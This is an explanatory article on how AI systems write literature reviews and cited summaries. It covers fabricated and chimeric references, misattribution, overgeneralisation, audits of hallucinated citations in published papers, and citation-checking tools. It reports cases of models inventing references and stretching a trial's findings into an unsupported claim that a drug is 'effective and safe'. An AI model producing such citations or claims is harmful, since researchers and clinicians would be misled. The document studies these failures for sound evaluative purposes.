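# AI-assisted literature reviews and scientific summaries: misattribution, overclaiming and safeguards

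## How AI systems produce literature reviews, and what accurate reporting requires

A literature review is an account of what researchers have already published on a question. Most scientific papers open with a short one, and longer, free-standing reviews help doctors choose treatments and governments set policy. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues point out in *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) that reading and synthesising the papers is also how researchers come to know a field well enough to do good work in it.

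In a narrative review, the author chooses the papers, arranges them by theme or argument, and need not explain why any study was included or left out. A systematic review follows a stated protocol for finding, selecting, appraising and combining all relevant studies, so that another team could repeat the work and, ideally, arrive at the same set of studies. *Leveraging LLMs for Semi-Automatic Corpus Filtration in Systematic Literature Reviews* (2025) outlines the steps under PRISMA, a widely adopted framework for systematic reviews: search databases by keyword, remove duplicates, screen titles and abstracts, then read the full texts of the remaining papers.

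A good literature review may occupy a team for years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Zabaleta and Lin's *SciLitBench* (2026). They describe a systematic review of research on review automation that began with 42,981 records and ended with 888 papers. Academics at Oxford and Imperial College London estimate that AI could make literature reviews nearly 20 times faster, with human oversight, according to Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (2026). Lahlou and colleagues, who compared six versions of one review made with differing amounts of AI help, expect a smaller saving. The user has to have read enough of the literature to notice the AI's mistakes, and that reading takes time.

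In a March 2026 survey of 10,480 researchers, nearly half said they frequently used AI for gathering information and editing, according to Springer Nature's *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026). About three quarters of the tools they mentioned were general-purpose AI models, and they mentioned specialised literature tools much less often. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji studied 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average user's scientific messages.

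### Models, retrieval and agents

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained to predict and produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its basic training is to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, and Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) stress in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* that this objective does not include whether the text is true. Later training helps, but an LLM without a search tool still has only what training left in its internal numbers. When asked for a reference, it cites from memory, which means it produces text in the form of a reference, with authors, a title and a journal. The result is often correct for a famous paper, because its details appeared many times in the training text, but for an obscure paper it may be a plausible blend.

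In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first fetches documents and then writes its answer from them. Typically, the software searches a collection for passages close in meaning to the question, places the best matches in the model's input, and asks the model to answer with citations to them. Each citation then points to a document the system had, which largely prevents citations to papers that do not exist. The sentence may still misstate the document, because the model composes it word by word, and Li and colleagues warn that the boundary between retrieved text and the model's stored knowledge can blur. They also describe a third arrangement, in which the system writes first and looks for supporting sources afterwards. A source found this way had no part in producing the claim, so its support for the claim needs particularly careful checking.

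A deep research agent is an LLM system that searches and reads many sources over many steps and writes a cited report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the searching part to three actions: run a web search, open a page, or stop. After each action, the model chooses again with a longer history to work from. A search returns only titles, addresses and short snippets, so the agent must open a page to read more of it. *Deep Research* (2025) describes full research agents that also plan sub-questions, revise a working memory as evidence comes in, and write the report. The user types one request and gets back several pages of referenced prose, but few users will inspect the dozens of small decisions that produced it.

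### From a question to a cited sentence

Suppose a doctor asks an AI system whether dulaglutide, an injected drug for type 2 diabetes, works in teenagers. The system has to turn the request into a query and may pick the wrong words. If it searches for "teenagers" but the paper on the main trial uses "youths", a keyword database may not return the paper. *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (Kudelka, 2026) compared four widely available tools with a librarian's search and found that requests in everyday language often produced too few papers and little overlap with the librarian's set. Boolean queries, which join terms with AND, OR and NOT, produced more traceable records, but repeated runs still returned different papers.

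The search engine or database then ranks its results, and the system usually takes only those at the top. A relevant trial that ranks lower, or that appears in a journal the database does not cover, is left out. *PARIS* (2026), a proposal for an automated review system, observes that good writing later on cannot recover it.

Screening separates relevant records from irrelevant ones, first by title and abstract and then by full text. The serious mistake is to discard a study that belonged in the review, and how often that happens depends a good deal on how the reviewer sets the threshold. Zabaleta and Lin pooled votes from several models and let a record through on relatively few of them. In their test set, they kept every relevant paper and cut human screening work by about 90%, but fewer than three in ten of the records that got through were relevant.

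An AI system may write about a trial from its abstract alone, because abstracts are mostly free while many full texts are behind paywalls. An abstract has room for little beyond the main result. A side effect reported only in the full text would then be missing from the review, with no sign that anything had been left out.

The system extracts details from whatever text it has: who took part, what they received, what happened, and which limitations were reported. Zabaleta and Lin tested 22 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on this task. Accuracy on publication year was 97%, but even the strongest models recovered only a quarter of the limitations that human annotators had recorded. The test did not include the leading proprietary models, which may do better. Omissions at this stage matter because a limitation that was never extracted can't be used to qualify a claim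 written three steps later.

Then the system combines the findings. It may count two studies as agreeing when they tested different doses or measured different outcomes, or give a small, weak trial the same weight as a large one. When it writes the review, it tends to drop qualifiers, so "improved blood sugar over 26 weeks" becomes "improves blood sugar". Peters and Chin-Yee found that most of the models they tested broadened claims in this way (*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*).

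The system adds citations last, and it may attach the wrong one, such as a paper on the same drug that reports a different outcome. Readers tend to trust citations before opening them. In Elsevier's *How AI is transforming researchers daily work*, 59% of researchers say they trust AI tools more when references appear automatically. The prose will read well even if an earlier step introduced an error, and *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for science, names faithfulness rather than fluency as the main constraint on automated reviewing.

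### Five questions to ask of a cited sentence

Citations are usually checked in claim-citation pairs, each made up of one statement and the source cited for it. A citation can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so it is better to ask five narrower questions about each pair than to ask only whether the citation is right.

1. Does the cited work exist? If not, the citation is a fabricated reference. A catalogue search will often settle this without anyone reading a paper.
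2. Does the work support the sentence? It does if a reader of the source would agree that the statement is there. Answering this means finding the relevant passage.
3. Does the author hold the view? Papers are full of statements that their authors do not endorse, such as rival theories, quotations, and hypotheses that the data went on to refute. Crediting a claim, number or view to someone who did not state it is misattribution, and catching it can mean reading well beyond the matching passage.
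4. Are scope and certainty kept? Overgeneralisation is stating a finding for a wider group, time or use than the source does. Certainty distortion is a change in how confidently a claim is expressed, for instance when "may reduce" becomes "reduces".
5. Does the review as a whole reflect the evidence? No claim-citation pair can answer this one, however carefully someone checks it, because the trouble may lie in studies that the review never mentions.

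The first four questions concern faithfulness, which is agreement between a summary and its source, whether or not the source is true. If researchers invent their trial data, an accurate summary of their paper is faithful but false. A summary can also go beyond its source and turn out to be correct. Peters and Chin-Yee took the original text as their standard and did not judge whether its conclusions were warranted. This makes checking practical, since checking faithfulness requires comparing two texts, while checking truth may require reading the rest of the field and perhaps running a new experiment. Citations cannot guarantee that a claim is true because, as Li and colleagues put it, "evidence-backed claims can still be false". A review that faithfully summarises a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction misleads its readers, even though every sentence matches the source. This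 is why appraising the studies is part of a reviewer's job.

### The dulaglutide trial

Peters and Chin-Yee quote a trial of dulaglutide in youths with type 2 diabetes, some of whom were also taking metformin or basal insulin (two standard treatments). The trial found that over 26 weeks, a weekly injection of either 0.75 mg or 1.5 mg was "superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control" (keeping blood sugar within a healthy range). The drug had no effect on body mass index. When Peters and Chin-Yee tested Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B in March 2025, the model turned this into the claim that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for better glycaemic control in young people with the disease.

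The model was summarising a real abstract here, so the paper exists. By contrast, the invented sentence "A five-year follow-up found that dulaglutide protects young patients' kidneys" would become a fabricated reference if it came with authors, a journal and page numbers for a follow-up that nobody carried out.

The trial only partly supports the summary. Its conclusion backs the claim about blood sugar, at least against placebo, but contains nothing about safety. A checker would have to look for side effects elsewhere in the paper before accepting the word "safe". A clearer failure, also invented, would be to cite the same trial for the claim "Dulaglutide lowered BMI in youths with type 2 diabetes". The source is real and on the right topic, but the trial found that the drug did not lower BMI.

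The easiest question to overlook is whether an author holds the view attributed to them. An invented example is "Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option for youths." Peters and Chin-Yee quote those words as an example of a bad summary and take no position on how well the drug works. Software that searched for matching text would still find a match, because the paper exists and contains the key words in that order.

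The real summary fails most clearly on scope. It omits the doses, the 26 weeks, the comparison with placebo, the other medicines and the absence of any effect on BMI, and it changes "was superior" to "is effective". Peters and Chin-Yee worry that a practitioner could act on the wider claim. Every summary leaves something out, so omission alone is not the fault. A version written for comparison reads, "Over 26 weeks, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo in youths with type 2 diabetes but did not affect their BMI." It is five words longer than the model's sentence and still omits the doses and the other medicines, which a prescriber would need but a general reader could probably do without. The model did little to distort the certainty of the result, because the trial's authors had also stated it without a hedge. An invented summary that began "Doctors can be certain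 that dulaglutide will control blood sugar" would distort it.

For the question about the whole review, suppose a review of dulaglutide in young people contains the careful sentence above, correctly cited, as its only evidence, and its search missed two other trials (also invented) that found no benefit. The sentence would pass every check against its source, but readers would wrongly think the question was settled.

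The selection of papers can change a review's political slant without anyone intending it. Lahlou and colleagues gave one LLM the same prompt about changing food systems twice, once with papers the model had selected and once with papers the researchers had selected. The two selections overlapped by only 20%. The prompt didn't specify a slant, but the model used its own selection to write a mainstream, politically neutral review and the researchers' selection to write a critical one that addressed who holds power.

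## References to works that do not exist

A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is fabricated. The author may have misspelt the title, left half of it out, or cited a thesis or workshop paper that the large indexes don't cover. A reader could still find the work in each of these cases with some effort.

In *Fabricated citations*, an audit of biomedical papers in *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) call a reference fabricated only if they can't find its title in any of four databases. They regard a reference to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID" as a probable mistake because the closest real title describes "the transition to early adulthood for people with intellectual disabilities".

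Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, make a similar distinction in computing papers. They treat a title as merely rephrased if the listed authors published something similar at the cited location. They call a citation "fully mysterious" if the location does not exist or holds an unrelated paper, and web searches find nothing similar. Some citations are hard to classify this way. The researchers traced one mysterious title to an unfinished document with empty figures on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can upload a paper. Someone had uploaded it on the day of the submission deadline for the conference where the citing paper appeared.

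Other references are hard to classify because they combine parts of real ones. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, calls these chimeric references. One credits Lin, Chen and Liu with a 2024 conference paper titled "ContrastiveMix: Overcoming Code-mixing Dilemmas in Multilingual Spoken Language Understanding". A paper on ContrastiveMix did appear at that conference, but Do, Lee and Hwang wrote it, and it was about information retrieval across languages. İlter counts the reference as fabricated because no publication has that title and those authors. A reference to a real, identifiable paper with an altered title or a wrong author name counts only as a metadata error.

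### Citing from memory

When a model cites from memory, the topic suggests likely journals and years, some prominent names and typical title words. The exact title and full author list cannot be inferred from the topic, so if the model did not memorize them in training, it fills them in with whatever is most probable.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. More than half of the 24,518 responses (55.4%) gave titles that matched no paper in any of four databases. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was usually right and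 the co-authors were invented. This is probably because other papers mention a work mostly by its first author and "et al.", so the co-authors' names appear much less often in training text.

The share of responses with fabricated references ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Opus 4.8's rate was low largely because it declined 52.1% of the requests. Of the references it did supply, 21.3% were fabricated. Across the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%.

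The newest models may do much better. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report from November 2026, describes a Stanford study that reran prompts from older papers on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest almost never invented references. Bienz and colleagues also could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce an entirely fabricated citation, although it still got authors and identifiers wrong. The models in the 26-model test had a harder task, to name one paper that fit a particular passage, and the newest of them dates from May 2026. Models probably now rarely invent references on well-known topics, but the evidence on obscure topics is less reassuring.

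In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models, mostly small or mid-sized, for papers in four fields and checked 69,557 citations against three databases. The failure rate varied by field. It was 26.6% in language processing and AI, where much of the literature is freely available online, and 50.1% in structural engineering, where much of it is behind paywalls. All ten models did worse when asked for recent papers than for seminal ones (74.1% against 55.0% overall). Recent work has had less time to accumulate mentions, and some of it appeared after the models' training data ended.

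Naser's headline hallucination rates, from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, overestimate how often the models fabricated citations. The software scored each citation out of 100 for how well its title, authors and year matched a database record, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. But 58.3% of the citations that failed scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser had another model search the web for 75 of these, 71 turned out to be real. Counting every citation in that band as real lowers the rates to between 9.3% and 23.8% and changes the ranking of the models.

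Naser's control prompt told the models not to cite anything, and none of the 3,030 control responses contained a citation. This shows only that the models followed the instruction, so it does not support Naser's further conclusion that models fabricate citations only when asked for them.

Models seldom invent the same paper, so agreement between them is a useful sign that a citation is real. Only 16.5% of titles that a single model produced matched a database record, compared with 87.4% of those that two models produced and 95.6% of those from three or more. Repeating the request to one model also helps. Citations that appeared in at least two of three runs matched 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that appeared once. Some of the agreement between models may be an artefact, since in part of the experiment they chose papers from a supplied list. Keeping only titles that several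 models produce also favours famous work. It would discard a real but obscure paper that only one model produced, even though that may be the paper the reader of a literature review most needs.

Retrieval protects best against invented references when the software copies the title, authors and identifier directly from a catalogue record. Topaz and colleagues recommend supplying the full record because a model that receives only a title may still invent the co-authors. The catalogue must also be reliable; fabricated works have begun to appear in Google Scholar because published papers cite them.

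### The audit of 111 million references

Tests like these measure what models produce before anyone checks it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025 to see how much of this output reaches the literature. The papers came from three preprint servers, which host papers posted before peer review, and from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles.

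Zhao and colleagues first searched for each title in an index built from two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of references. Many of the rest pointed to websites and other non-academic material. A small LLM removed these, which left 2.33% unmatched, and a second attempt at extracting the titles cut this to 1.54%. The researchers then looked up the remainder in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or if several papers cited a work with the same title.

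A reference that failed every matching step could still be real, so the researchers compared rates over time rather than labeling individual references as fabricated. The unmatched rate was fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and they treated that level as the normal rate of failures caused by typing errors and gaps in the indexes. They attribute the excess since then to hallucination. If 0.50% of references had failed to match before 2023 (an invented figure) and 0.77% failed in August 2025, the estimated rate of hallucinated references for that month would be 0.27%.

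| Collection | Papers examined | References | Estimated share hallucinated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

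The last figure for PubMed Central must refer to the whole archive, because the sample contains only about 5,000 papers a month. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year.

The steepest rise in hallucinated references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research agents, which automate citing, may explain the delay. That would be surprising if retrieval prevents most fabrication, and they can't tell from their data which tools people used. The evidence linking hallucinated references to LLMs in general is stronger. Subfields of arXiv whose abstracts show more signs of LLM writing also have more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same holds for individual papers.

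The rise is spread across many papers with a small share of unmatched references, rather than concentrated in a few wholly fake ones. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. Authors seem to be accepting a model's suggestions, most of them real, without opening each one. These authors tend to be less experienced. Before 2023, last authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62.1% fewer papers than last authors on comparable papers, though the gap in PubMed Central was only 27.4%.

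Hallucinated references also give credit to people who did not earn it. Zhao and colleagues tried to link the names in arXiv reference lists to real researchers. They succeeded less often with hallucinated references than with real ones, which suggests that many of the names are invented. The real researchers they found in hallucinated references had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable genuine references, and were somewhat more likely to have male names.

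The genuine references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors. This probably matters more than the bias in the invented references, because there are many more genuine ones. Naser found a similar bias in what models recall. The real papers the models named had median citation counts between about 360 and 1,130, in fields where the typical paper has 50 to 100 citations.

Existing checks stop few of these references. Manuscripts that arXiv moderators rejected had 4.5 times the hallucination rate of those they accepted, but an estimated 78.8% of non-existent references still got through. This is unsurprising, since moderators are not asked to audit reference lists.

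To test whether journals catch hallucinated references, Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions. They report that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. This figure depends on how well they separated hallucinations from ordinary match failures, since a reference to a real but unindexed work would also survive peer review.

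### The Lancet audit

Maxim Topaz, who led the Lancet audit, had a personal reason to start it. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, about using a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checking all the references. A journal editor still found one that did not exist.

Topaz and colleagues scanned 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection from January 2023 to February 2026. They looked up each reference's PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to a paper, and compared the record with the reference as given in the citing paper. When the two didn't match, they used software and an LLM to filter out formatting problems, then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.

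They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 to 56.9.

Topaz told 林 that reviews had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Reviews also have longer reference lists, so the higher rate doesn't show that a given reference in a review is more likely to be fabricated. Fabricated references in reviews may still do more damage, because clinical guidelines draw on reviews. At the time of the audit, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

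Topaz and colleagues do not attribute every case to AI. Some may have come from paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake or low-quality papers, or from authors who cheated without help.

### Why the two audits disagree

Both teams examined PubMed Central but got very different numbers. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% implies 0.14 hallucinated references per paper, or roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers. The Lancet figure for early 2026 is 57 per 10,000 (the number of affected papers is lower still, at about 36 per 10,000). Different units can't explain the roughly 25-fold gap, because both figures count references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025 alone is twice the Lancet team's total for over three years.

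Much of the gap probably comes from which references each team examined. Topaz and colleagues checked only the 77% of references that had a PubMed identifier. Nonexistent papers have no identifier, so the audit included a fabricated reference only if it carried another paper's number, and excluded the rest along with websites and books. The team then filtered out doubtful cases, which kept precision high (about 91% of the references it classed as fabricated were fabricated), but it did not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that it caught. The Lancet count is therefore best read as a minimum.

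Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high or too low. They attribute the whole increase in unmatched titles to hallucination, so the estimate would be too high if authors had simply begun to cite more work that the catalogues miss. But they also accept any title that several papers cite, so they miss a fabricated reference once other authors have copied it. They consider their estimate a lower bound, mainly because their matching allows for spelling and formatting errors.

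Hand-checked samples give rates closer to the higher figure, although they are small and come from computing. Bienz and colleagues checked the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four computing conferences. They found no mysterious citations in 2021 and 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers. That is about 1,080 per 10,000 papers, including rephrased titles. İlter checked surveys of LLM research and judged 0.14% of their references to be fabricated, about a third of Zhao and colleagues' rate for arXiv but ten times the Lancet rate of about 0.014%. Biomedicine may well be more careful than computing, but probably not by enough to make 57 per 10,000 a realistic total.

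### False alarms

In January 2026, İlter reported in the first version of the study that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced, and attributed this to AI. After a reader asked how this figure fitted with the study's own breakdown of the failures, İlter rechecked the data. The correction, published in November, reported that 13 of 9,012 references, or 0.14%, were fabricated.

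Most of the original "phantoms" were errors made by the software that read the papers. It extracted references from PDF files, where spaces between words often disappear, so a valid identifier could merge with the web address after it and fail to resolve. Of the 939 phantoms, 208 matched no reference in the papers' source files and were probably scraps of tables and captions. None of the 939 was fabricated. The software had extracted no citations from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the thirteen real fabrications.

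The second audit used the authors' source files, which removed most of these errors, but fabricated references remained hard to catch. The software classed eight of the thirteen as partial matches because their titles closely resembled real ones. Two had the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so looking up the identifier would have seemed to confirm them. An automatic comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine chimeric references. İlter found the rest by reading the entries, with help from an AI assistant but no second human checker.

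Even a very good detector raises mostly false alarms when fabrication is rare. Suppose that 270 of 100,000 references are fabricated, the rate Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central, and that a detector catches 95% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. It will correctly flag about 257 references and wrongly flag about 997, so only about one flag in five will be correct. Raising the catch rate to 100% would hardly change this, because the false alarms come from the much larger number of real references. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make about 72% of the flags correct.

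*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) audited research on computing education. Automatic checks flagged 464 references as possibly hallucinated, and manual checking confirmed 30 of them, or about one in fifteen.

Available tools wrongly flag far more than 1% of sound references. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems ranging from wrong identifiers to works they could not verify. RefChecker caught the most problems, 32 of the 33, but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker, the most cautious tool, wrongly flagged 20 sound references and missed 15 of the problems. The test covered only three documents, so the exact rates could easily differ elsewhere, but badly parsed PDFs and gaps in databases will cause trouble with any paper.

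An author's risk of a false alarm grows with the length of the reference list. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of real references, and its errors are independent, an honest paper with 51 references has a 40% chance of at least one flag. This matters when a flag can lead to a paper's rejection. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of citation checkers, the machine-learning conference ICLR screened its 2026 submissions automatically and reported a significant false-positive rate, though it rejected papers only for confirmed hallucinations. İlter recommends that checkers report "not found" separately from "not checked", so that a database outage or an unreadable entry doesn't count as evidence against the author.

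## Real sources that do not support the claim

OpenEvidence is an AI tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations in the tool's answers to 150 prompts and confirmed no fabricated references. They did not check whether the cited papers supported the answers, and a real, recent paper from a leading journal may still not contain the claim it is cited for.

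A model may cite a real paper for a claim the paper does not support because it has seen only the abstract, or even only the title. Samsonau (2026), in *sciwrite-lint*, notes that the model may then fill in plausible details without telling the user. Fetching the full text removes this cause but not others.

### The "according to" test

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose a simple test of whether a source supports a statement. The statement passes if an ordinary reader of the source would agree with it when it is prefaced by "According to this source". They call such a statement "attributable to identified sources".

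A statement has to make sense before anyone can check it against a source. Nobody can check "He was 25 years old" without knowing from the context that it means "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". Rashkin and colleagues therefore first asked annotators whether they understood the statement, without showing them the source, because a reader who has seen the source may fill in what the statement leaves out. The researchers then asked whether the source supported all of the statement. A statement failed if it was misleadingly worded, left out context or slightly changed a detail. The annotators did not judge whether the source itself was true or reliable.

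This test applies to one statement at a time. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) uses two measures to score a whole text. Citation recall is the share of statements that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the statement they are attached to.

Suppose a short text makes five statements and has eight citations. The first statement has one citation, which fully supports it. The second has two, and either would be enough. The third says that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol; one of its two sources covers heart health and the other covers cholesterol. The fourth has one good citation and one irrelevant one. The fifth has a single citation, which doesn't support it. Four of the five statements are supported, so recall is 80%. Six of the eight citations are useful,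 so precision is 75%. The two cycling sources count as useful because they support the statement only together. If a third source had covered both benefits, they would not have counted.

Liu and colleagues had people rate four AI search engines in early 2023. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the statements (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the statement they were attached to (precision). Both measures are needed, because a system could raise its recall by citing every page on the web after each statement, though few of those citations would be relevant, and a text with one good citation and twenty uncited statements has perfect precision. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less precise citations. Liu and colleagues suspect that engines which copied closely from web pages cited them accurately but answered the question less well.

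### Hard cases

Many sentences make more than one claim. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues give the example of an AI system that wrote that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, or roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The press release it cited gives the $1 billion figure but not the percentage. The sentence fails Rashkin and colleagues' standard. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of research reports, would rate it partially supported. A checker that first split the sentence in two would record one supported claim and one unsupported claim. The grading instructions that Hirsch and colleagues adapted are looser still. They define full support as support for "most information in the statement", so a long sentence with one wrong detail might pass.

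Support can also depend on inference. A source that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports the statement that Harrison was 25, even if it doesn't include the number 25. In a harder case from Rashkin and colleagues, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these films make up the trilogy. *CompareDR* allows several sources to support a claim jointly but tells the judge not to supply missing premises. Under that rule, a review could add up the participants in a trial's two groups, but it could not cite a trial in adults for the claim that a drug is safe for teenagers.

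A third difficulty is the secondary source, such as a review article cited for a finding that first appeared in a trial. Such a citation passes the "according to" test if the review reports the finding, but many researchers still count it as an error. Baethge and Jergas (2025) give three reasons in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*: readers don't find the claim in its original form, the review's authors get credit for other people's data, and secondary citations are often inaccurate. It seems best to count such a citation as supported but record it separately, since the remedy is to read and cite the trial.

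Finally, a correct claim can carry the wrong citation. One report in Hirsch and colleagues' study cited a World Bank document for figures on central banks' reserves, but the system had taken them from a different World Bank document. *CompareDR* asks for two verdicts in such cases, one on whether the original citation supports the claim and one on whether any available evidence does. A better source found later can change only the second. The distinction is useful because a false claim can mislead a reader directly, whereas a true claim with a bad citation mostly wastes the time of anyone checking it. *CompareDR* also instructs the judge not to count a failed download as evidence against the claim.

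Wrong citations may be hard to eliminate because models write statements and cite sources through partly separate processes. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss found that a retrieval-augmented model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the statement's source.

### SourceCheckup

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Its pipeline, SourceCheckup, produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one such statement.

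*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, covered five models and explains how SourceCheckup works. GPT-4 read a medical web page and wrote a question about it. The model under test answered and listed its sources. GPT-4 then split the answer into separate statements, software downloaded the sources, and GPT-4 compared every statement with every source. A statement passed if any source in the answer supported it, so adding irrelevant sources or putting a citation beside the wrong sentence did not lower the model's score. SourceCheckup is therefore a lenient measure of recall and does not measure precision.

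Three doctors checked 284 of the pairs in the earlier version. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88.0% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85.2% of the time on average. Doctors also reviewed 110 cases in which GPT-4 had found no support for a statement by the search-enabled model, and agreed with GPT-4 in 105 of them.

Some of the failures could have harmed a patient. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), written by members of the team, describes an answer with a recommended starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less of it. Another answer included the claim that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but the conclusion in its source was that "the assumed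 equal impact of each criterion lacks support".

The earlier data also suggest that the 30% figure should not be read as the share of citations that are wrong. Search-enabled GPT-4 made about six statements per answer, and 69% of them were supported. If the unsupported statements had been spread randomly, only about one answer in ten would have been fully supported, but 54% were. The unsupported statements were therefore concentrated in certain answers, partly because more than a fifth of the answers gave no sources. If those answers were of typical length, they would account for about two thirds of the unsupported statements. When the model did cite a page, the page nearly always supported something in the answer.

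The models gave fully supported answers to nearly 80% of questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, but to about 30% of those based on posts to a Reddit medical forum. A single source can often answer the Mayo Clinic questions. The Reddit questions were more open-ended and often needed several sources, which makes them more like the questions literature reviews try to answer. Newer models have replaced all of those tested in both versions, so the rates no longer describe current tools.

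### More searching, less support

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models as deep research agents on questions drawn from a pool of 130. For each claim-citation pair, software tested whether the link opened. An LLM judge then decided whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the specific facts.

Twelve of the 14 models had working links more than 94% of the time. Among the 11 frontier models, between 81% and 96% of the cited pages were on topic, but only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the pairs passed the factual test. Some newer versions did worse on this test than older ones. GPT-5.4 scored 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, compared with 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who opens a link and skims the page will usually see the right subject, and so will miss most of these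 failures.

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls (searches and similar actions) two of the agents could make.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: pairs with factual support | Claude Opus 4.6: pairs with factual support |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

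Scores for links and topics stayed above 92% at every depth. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall in factual support to information overload, since an agent that has gathered more passages has more chances to mix them up. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. An agent that searches more may also write longer reports with more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong.

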